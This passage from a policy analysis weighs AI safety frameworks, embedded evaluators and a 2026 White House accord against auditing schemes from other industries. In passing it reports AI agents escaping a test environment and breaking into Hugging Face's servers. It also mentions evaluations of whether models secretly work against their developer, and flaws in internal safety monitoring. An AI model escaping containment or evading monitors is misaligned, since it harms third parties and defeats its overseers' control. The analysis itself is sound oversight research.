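The strict rate also depends on the unit counted, and falls to 49 per cent if an evaluator counts whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments. Nobody has measured the same rate for other industries' standards, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually quiet about their changes.

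Evaluators should save every version of a developer's safety framework. A developer that cannot meet a commitment can delete it and then comply fully with the new text, and an auditor who reads only the latest version will not notice the deletion.

### How frameworks became legal duties

Developers now write these documents partly because the law requires them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act (CSET, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act, and one who does not sign must show compliance another way. Developers of the largest models must write a framework, assess four specified kinds of risk and produce a safety report for each model. They still choose how much risk is acceptable,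 but must do so before deciding whether to release a model.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish a justification within thirty days of any material change. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

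A developer that tests a model in 2026 may therefore be keeping a voluntary promise, obeying the law or both. Looking only at earlier years does not fully solve this problem, because the EU had already enacted the AI Act when most of the Seoul signatories wrote their frameworks, so those developers could expect to need a framework anyway. Anthropic also says that its voluntary framework helped to inform the rules in California, New York and the EU. If so, an evaluator who subtracts the effect of the law also subtracts part of what the voluntary frameworks achieved.

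Legal duties can also weaken a voluntary commitment. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum in the EU Code, saying this was "to align with regulatory obligations". The California law does not seem to have made revisions more transparent. Under the strict reading, developers did not fully identify 60 per cent of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five afterwards, though Zhu says so few revisions cannot establish cause.

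Anthropic has made it somewhat easier, perhaps unintentionally, to separate the effects of voluntary commitments from those of legislation. Just before the California law took effect, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. If Anthropic does something costly that only the voluntary policy requires, these laws are a less likely explanation. Gallagher criticises the split because the detailed promises are in the document that is not legally binding.

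### Why Anthropic added safeguards and later dropped its pause commitment

Two Anthropic decisions show how an evaluator can weigh a framework against other causes. In May 2025 the company applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk of a model helping to produce weapons was low. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

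Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives an inside account of both. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the 2026 revision at Anthropic. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The filters had to work in every product and on partners' platforms. Staff also had to handle requests for exemptions and complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common requirement to meet.

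Other explanations fit these safeguards less well. The filters cost money and annoyed customers, so Anthropic's immediate commercial interest was against adding them, although it also had a reputation to protect. The EU's duties for such models began three months later, and California's the following January. Some other developers have since added similar filters, which suggests either that they copied Anthropic or that Anthropic would eventually have added them anyway.

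Karnofsky's account is fairly good evidence that a framework changed practice, and better than a press release, because he describes specific work and admits failures. He doubts whether the filters were worth all the effort, and worries that the policy's focus on protecting model weights distracted from more ordinary security work. But he is judging a policy he helped design and run, and outsiders cannot see the records that would support his account.

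Anthropic had already loosened its pause commitment before the headlines of February 2026. The first version of the policy, in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its safety procedures. The second version, in October 2024, let it use temporary measures instead when it could not immediately put the ASL-3 protections in place. Zhu did not find this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version also widened an escape clause, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 removed the general commitment, and Anthropic now says it will delay development as needed only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

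Competition best explains this sequence. Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic removed the commitment when it began to look as though keeping it might severely hold the company back.

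Government pressure is a weaker explanation. The headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* links the change to threats from the US Department of Defense, but this shows only that the two happened at about the same time. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the commitment had already loosened in 2024. California did not pass its law until 2025, so the law cannot explain the 2024 change. The lack of stronger regulation probably mattered, since a law that made every developer pause would have removed the fear of falling behind.

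Competition could have influenced Anthropic through concern about revenue or through its belief that falling behind would leave less careful companies in charge. Either motive would lead it to drop the commitment, so the decision does not show which was stronger. Anthropic's behavior would be better evidence if it had a clear lead and a model whose risks it could not contain. Its promise to delay would then apply, and the argument that a delay only helps rivals would be much weaker.

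Anthropic's critics see the revision as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Axios reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index accused Anthropic and three other developers of "moving the goalposts" on similar commitments.

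Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment. He also argues that the old rules put staff under pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could stop the company's work. Anthropic adds that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone build a weapon.

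Williams and Freund first viewed the revision negatively but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a public risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals. They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

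Much of this dispute depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. If so, the revision removed a real protection. Otherwise, it changed little about the company's future conduct, but people who had trusted Anthropic because of the commitment had been relying on a protection that did not exist. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. In either case, the policy led Anthropic to build costly filters, but it did not make the company keep a commitment that might have stopped its main business.

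### Why OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording of its safety framework was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear, but no independent body had the authority to settle the question before the release.

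Commercial motives probably explain the release best. OpenAI had its most advanced coding model ready, and it chose the reading of the disputed rule that allowed the release. It may have sincerely believed that reading, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer it. The framework may still have had some effect, because OpenAI reported that it was activating safeguards associated with the High classification. But OpenAI acknowledged in the same safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

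The law and government pressure explain the release less well. California law already required OpenAI to follow its own framework, which was a reason to be more careful. The fine for a violation is too small to matter much to a company that Gallagher says was worth $730 billion, though OpenAI may have cared more about the bad publicity. Gallagher mentions no government pressure to release the model.

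A developer that shelves a model after poor safety tests may not have done so because of its framework. Businesses are unlikely to want an agent that deceives them or takes unauthorised actions, so the developer might be protecting its product as well as the public. Evaluators should also examine releases that went ahead after worrying test results, because studying only shelved models would miss cases in which a framework should have stopped a release but did not.

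## Embedded evaluators and the 2026 White House Accord

The critics who disputed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had to rely on documents OpenAI had published. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to internal systems, records or staff, and so can check more of what the company did. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. Later that month six companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for outside audits.

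The promises came after OpenAI revealed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down, and committed Anthropic to giving evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The accord did not cause these promises, because both came 17 days before it, but it could still have affected how the two companies kept them and whether the other signatories did anything similar.

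### What the six companies signed

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control and audit:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the model itself;
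2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it contains no penalty and puts no government agency in charge. It also has no rules on who qualifies as an independent auditor, how auditors should test, or whether anyone must publish the results. As with the 2023 pledges, each signatory largely decides for itself what counts as keeping its word. The accord is more specific about reporting. Auditors must report to the board committee, not only to the managers who want to launch a product.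 But the committee has no set procedure for when an auditor reports a serious problem.

The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, listed in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. (The White House now lists SpaceX as the signatory in place of xAI.)

| Date | What each company agreed to do by then |
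|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan for its technical controls with a timetable |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into force, and try to convene its independent board committee for a compliance review |

When Stan's account appeared on 6 December, the commitments were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing. The board committee promise is weaker than the others because, in the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting. A company could meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract, and the January deadline for standards by writing down what it already does.

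### What evaluators can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

In January 2026, before the accord, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often got limited access to models, limited information and little time.

Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is so far the only organisation in it. Six METR staff have had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors since October. Employees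 may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's two main arrangements. The terms come from NDTV and from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo Research's announcements at length.

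| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Testing models, including attempts to make them misbehave | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice; four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
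| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model from that run, with test and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, tests, results, some staff | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Finding faults during training by studying a model's internal workings | Model internals | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

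OpenAI's evaluators have far less access than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such evaluations yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

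thezvi raises a more basic objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This makes it hard to say whether OpenAI has kept the third part of the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments there, and for alignment that seems fair, since Apollo will examine whether safeguards would detect a misbehaving model. But the accord also names biological and chemical threats, which none of the four assessments covers. Anthropic has the nonprofit SecureBio reviewing the chapter on those threats in its August risk report, though SecureBio is in the first tier and needs approval to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* has proposed levels of assurance that would define how deep an audit must go, but the accord does not use them.

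### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and the main difference is that, unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators.

Payment varies more. METR pays for its own work at Anthropic and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in that work over five years. Anthropic's minimum share averages $200 million a year, nearly three times the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026. The terms thezvi lists for OpenAI's evaluators do not mention payment.

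Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator needs, among other things, financial independence from the company. A firm as large as Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but Faculty, the part of Accenture that leads the work, might find it harder to write a report that put the contract at risk. Anthropic accepts that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. In September, more than 100 AI researchers called for evaluators who have no other significant business with frontier developers and whose pay does not depend on their findings. Even these conditions may not be enough, because the auditors in Gujarat were lenient without being offered a bonus for it, knowing that a factory could hire somebody else the next year.

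An evaluator can also have a conflict of interest without receiving a fee. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. METR also depends on companies for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with developers affected the design of the exercise, including a "silent exit option" for companies, and made METR slower to contest redactions. This unusually candid admission suggests that a nonprofit with its own funding can still have reasons to go easy on a developer.

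### Who decides what the public can read

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One of these sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports.

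The terms Anthropic announced a week later allow it to require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

The first report under these terms shows that even a narrow category of redactions can remove much of the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation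 of it, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A developer's research methods are among its most valuable secrets, so reports on other subjects may lose less evidence to redaction.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that staff routinely dismiss a certain safety alert. If the records do not show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said, though it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI control over the kind of evidence that evaluators most need interviews to find. METR had proposed in October that developers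 allow private interviews with staff.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

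In *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He adds that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and the three researchers say in an open letter that he carefully removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext, and the researchers warn in the letter that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak freely.

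OpenAI says that an investigation found the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that their dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. It said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and remained committed to outside evaluation.

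The public statements do not include the messages or documents in dispute, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI instead chose METR as one of four evaluators in November, but acknowledged that the agreed scope was smaller than METR had proposed. All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

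The dismissals could weaken outside review even if OpenAI was right to make them, because employees who are unsure what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less. Evaluators could check for this by publishing how many employees they asked to interview, how many agreed and how many approached them unprompted. Low figures at OpenAI would be hard to interpret without the same figures from Anthropic, and the rule on unapproved staff would reduce them even without the dismissals.

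### What outside review has changed so far

Reviewers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found flaws in OpenAI's internal safety monitoring during a pilot last summer. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws that affected safeguards in use, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). If the fixes work, they are a change in practice at the third step of the outcome chain, and OpenAI might not have made them as soon without outsiders. The pilot ended in August, so it is evidence for embedded evaluation but not for the accord.

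Outside review has had a clearer effect on what the public knows. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came out in late August, and Korbak credits it with revealing the incident's scale. Boise State Public Radio links Altman's promise to the shock after details of the attack became known. The report may therefore have helped prompt the September promises, but Amodei's essay, a rival researcher's resignation and pressure from lawmakers came within the same few weeks, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

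Evaluators have also won better publication terms. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. By November, Apollo had the right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions. This improves the audits themselves and may lead to safer systems later.

None of these published accounts describes a developer delaying a release or stopping a training run because of an embedded evaluator. The arrangements are only weeks old, so this is weak evidence that they won't have that effect. Nobody can yet say whether a developer will follow an evaluator's advice when doing so is expensive.

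### The planned standards body

The signatories have no common standard for their auditors to apply, but three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, may soon write one. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported later that month that the companies were planning a body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

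According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report, the body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would also test models itself.

If the accrediting body refused to recognise auditors who lacked access or depended on one client, a company could no longer keep its promise under the accord by hiring a lenient auditor. But the largest developers would set the rules for their own auditors, and they might prefer rules that their existing arrangements already satisfy.

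The companies have modelled their proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. They had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. A private AI body would have neither those powers nor government supervision. It would also start without some of the accord's signatories. Organisers do not expect to evaluate Meta's models at first, and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

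### How to evaluate the accord as it takes effect

Evaluators of the 2023 commitments had no scores from before the companies signed. Evaluators of the accord can at least partly avoid this problem by recording what companies are doing before each deadline passes. The next table lists what they could record.

| Part of the accord | Record before the deadline | Possible sign of a real change |
|---|---|---|
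| Internal controls | Share of internal AI activity that staff or software monitor; rules for stopping a training run | Monitoring covers more, or the rules become stricter |
| Internal team | Staff, budget, and a dated list of known safety faults | The company fixes faults sooner |
| External auditor | Existing contracts, access and publication terms | The auditor sees records that outsiders could not see before, and retests the fixes |
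| Board committee | Past meetings on safety and what they decided | A bad report changes or delays a launch |

The minimum internal standards due in January especially need such a baseline, because each company can write its own standard. If a company's standard contains 40 controls and 36 of them were already working in November, the company would have to add only 4 to conform fully in January. As with safety frameworks, an evaluator should also save every draft of the standard.

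Most of these records are private. Companies could deposit dated copies with their auditors or a law firm now and release them in two or three years, when they would be less useful to competitors. A baseline from early December is already too late for some measures, because Anthropic announced its work with Accenture on 18 September and OpenAI chose its evaluators before it agreed to the December dates. Evaluators of those two companies should look for records from before 12 September. The METR and Charnock studies from early 2026 describe how outside assessments worked then.

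The companies admitted evaluators at different times, so a comparison like Vannutelli's study of Italian municipalities might be possible. METR's team at Anthropic had started by 15 October, OpenAI signed its agreements 32 days later, and the last signatories have until 31 December. Researchers could check whether practices improved first at Anthropic, then at OpenAI, and then at the others.

But the whole sequence takes only 11 weeks. Apollo's first assessment lasts four months, so every signatory should have an auditor before Apollo finishes. Six companies are also too few to rule out chance. Even if they had started in random order, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that the first two to start would be the two that improved most. The order was not random, because OpenAI was responding to a scandal and Anthropic had volunteered. Even the starting dates are unclear, because METR had already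 worked inside OpenAI during the summer and had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year.

A second possible comparison is with companies that did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon are the closest American candidates, and Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek could be added. If the signatories improved their controls much more than these companies did, the accord could explain the difference. However, Microsoft's chief executive has welcomed embedded evaluators, so the accord may have influenced Microsoft too. The Chinese and European developers work under different laws and began with different practices.

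Lawsuits and planned laws complicate both comparisons. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state called the company's loss of control of its agents. That month Australia also announced that it would legally require frontier developers to permit independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The accord raises the possibility that its measures will become law, so a company might hire an auditor now to prepare. Australia's plan would cover both signatories and non-signatories, but the lawsuit affects only OpenAI and could make the accord look more effective than it is.

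Process tracing is therefore likely to be more useful than either comparison, and Meta may be the most informative company to study. Zuckerberg has argued that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, although he also praised the accord's audits. If Meta had no plans for an embedded evaluator in August, and its records show that managers arranged one in December because of the deadline, the accord probably caused the hiring. Researchers would then need to trace what problems the auditor found, whether Meta fixed them, and whether the auditor tested the fixes.

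## What separates schemes that changed behaviour from schemes that did not

The accord is too new to have much of a record, but its features can be compared with those of older schemes. The table covers all eight cases, and its study design column rates how well the best research on each separates the scheme's effect from what companies would have done anyway.

| Case | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who pays the checker | What is published | What failure costs | Outcome measured | Study design | Finding |
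|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Trade association | Companies themselves; outside auditors since 2005 | The company | Little | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Toxic emissions; serious accidents | Strong: members against non-members | No cut in emissions; accidents uncertain |
| Gujarat audits, new system | The state | Randomly assigned auditors, rechecked by colleges | Central fund | Nothing; the regulator gets the reports | Closure or loss of power | False reports; pollution | Very strong: lottery | 80% fewer false reports; probably less pollution |
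| Nuclear peer review | Industry institute | Institute staff and peers | All operators | Nothing | Dearer insurance; peer pressure | Unplanned shutdowns | Weak: no non-members | Risk halved; institute's share unknown |
| Security and AI certificates | Government, ISO/IEC or a start-up | Usually a certifier the company picks | The company | That the company passed | Lost certificate, sometimes lost contracts | Survey answers; insurance claims | Weak: no earlier measurements | Fewer claims, cause uncertain; AI certificates untested |
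| Public scoring | The scorer | The scorer | The scorer or its funders | Scores by company | Bad publicity | Error rates; disclosure; graded practices | Fair for Gender Shades, weak for the indexes | Errors fell sharply; more disclosure; no clear gain in safety practices |
| White House commitments, 2023 | White House and companies | Researchers, afterwards | Not the companies | What companies choose | Bad publicity | Published evidence of conformity | Very weak: one score, after signing | 53% of points; effect unknown |
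| Safety frameworks | Each developer | Mostly nobody outside | Usually nobody | The framework | Bad publicity; fines in California since 2026 | Wording; single decisions | Weak: a few traced decisions | Anthropic built costly filters but dropped its pause commitment |
| Embedded evaluators and the accord | Mostly each company | Evaluators the company picks | The company or the evaluator | Reports with redactions | Bad publicity | Faults found and fixed | Too early | Some reported fixes; no known delay to a release |

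The clearest changes came in Gujarat and after Gender Shades. In both cases, someone independent of the company measured a specific number and could repeat the measurement. This may be why the schemes worked, and it is also why researchers could tell that they did. Peer review or a safety framework might do as much good and leave less evidence. Researchers could also measure emissions under Responsible Care but found no benefit, so easy measurement does not guarantee a good result.

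Eight such varied cases are too few to compare statistically, so contrasts within them are more useful. Outside audits made no measurable difference to emissions under Responsible Care, whose standard did not limit emissions. Honest audits in Gujarat did little to change plants that the regulator seldom punished. Bad publicity seems to have been enough to make the face-analysis companies fix their problem, which was cheap to do. A voluntary standard probably needs only mild pressure when compliance is cheap or profitable, but much more when compliance means giving up revenue or a lead over competitors.

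### Criteria with evidence of effect

Independence has the best support of any criterion, because results improved in both the Gujarat trial and the Italian reform when clients could no longer choose their auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes rules such as waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a limit on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other fields often set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, which might be impractical with so few frontier developers to audit. The evidence for these rules is weaker than the evidence for taking away the client's choice.

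Auditors also need oversight. The successful package in Gujarat included repeat measurements to check their work, though the trial could not isolate the effect of these checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The paper also cites financial auditing research that found better results when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

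Some evidence suggests that schemes change behaviour when their findings can lead to penalties. In Gujarat, the plants with the most to fear from the regulator cut pollution most, but they may also have had the cheapest reductions available. Philadelphia Electric replaced its managers only when it needed permission to restart a reactor. A scheme can leave the penalty to someone else, as long as its findings reach them.

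The Italian reform and the Gujarat regulator's own inspections both suggest that competence matters as well as independence. In AI, few organisations have every skill an audit needs. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, rate the large accounting firms highly for reviewing compliance and handling secrets but poorly for AI expertise. They rate evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research highly for AI expertise but poorly for experience of compliance reviews. Pairing an accounting firm with an evaluator would cover most of the gaps, but each might blame the other for a missed fault.

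The evidence on whether publishing results changes behaviour is mixed. Naming companies seems to have helped in Gender Shades, but good ratings can backfire, and secrecy may have made nuclear operators more candid. Publishing results is probably most useful when no regulator, insurer or customer would otherwise learn them.

### Criteria that rest mainly on reasoning

The case for specific requirements is that an auditor cannot find a breach of a rule that almost any conduct would satisfy. The contrast between Gujarat's numerical limits and Responsible Care's vague codes fits this argument, but the two schemes differed in many other ways. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) describe an unusually specific Chinese standard for generative AI. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The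 second limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. Hadfield and Clark say the standard's effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown. A developer could still train its model to pass the test without making it safer in other situations.

The case for access rests on similar reasoning, since an auditor cannot check what the company hides. The reviewers who found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring needed internal information, which shows that access can reveal faults but does not show how often companies fix them. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that partial access can produce a finding that is accurate but misleading. An auditor might correctly conclude that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company's staff use a more dangerous model internally. The paper recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without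 good reason.

Giving reviewers access also carries risks. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a security weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. They suggest precautions such as recording which files reviewers open and dividing sensitive work among several people.

Controlled revision means that a developer cannot quietly weaken the standard it must meet. At a minimum, the developer should keep every version public and list each material change. The rules could also require an outsider to approve any weakening. Zhu's study of safety frameworks shows that developers often fail to explain changes, but nobody has tested whether such rules would make them keep burdensome commitments. For changes to the audited system itself, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that assurance should lapse or fall to a lower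 level when a material change undermines it, but there is no agreement yet on which changes are material.

### Existing rules for standards and certifiers

ISEAL (2021), a membership organisation for sustainability standards, publishes ten principles for credible schemes: sustainability impacts, collaboration, value creation, measurable progress, stakeholder engagement, transparency, impartiality, reliability, truthfulness and continual improvement. More than 400 people from 33 countries took part in the latest revision, which gives the list broad support among practitioners but is not evidence that schemes following the principles achieve more. ISEAL says the principles are not themselves criteria for evaluation.

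ISO and IEC have more detailed rules for certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021 covers bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers those that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI.

| Criterion | ISEAL's principles | ISO/IEC rules for certifiers |
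|---|---|---|
| Specific requirements | Tools must allow users to measure progress | Mostly left to the standard or scheme in question |
| Independence | Avoid or reduce conflicts of interest | No consultancy for the client on what the certifier certifies; the client may still choose and pay |
| Competence | Competent and accurate assessments | Detailed requirements, with AI knowledge added by 42006 |
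| Access | Not a separate principle | The client must open relevant records, sites and staff to the certifier |
| Checks on the auditor | Not a separate principle | Accreditation bodies use the rules to assess certifiers |
| Publication | Important information and evidence for claims | Certification status, but not normally the full audit report |
| Consequences | None specified for a company that fails | Suspension, withdrawal or a narrower certificate |
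| Controlled revision | Regular review and improvement | The client must report significant changes |

The ISO/IEC rules are stricter than some existing schemes. Many Cyber Essentials certifiers advise applicants on how to pass, which ISO/IEC 17021 would forbid if they were certifying a management system. But the rules still let the client choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. ISO/IEC 17021 identifies this as a threat to impartiality and relies on safeguards, such as having someone other than the auditor make the final decision.

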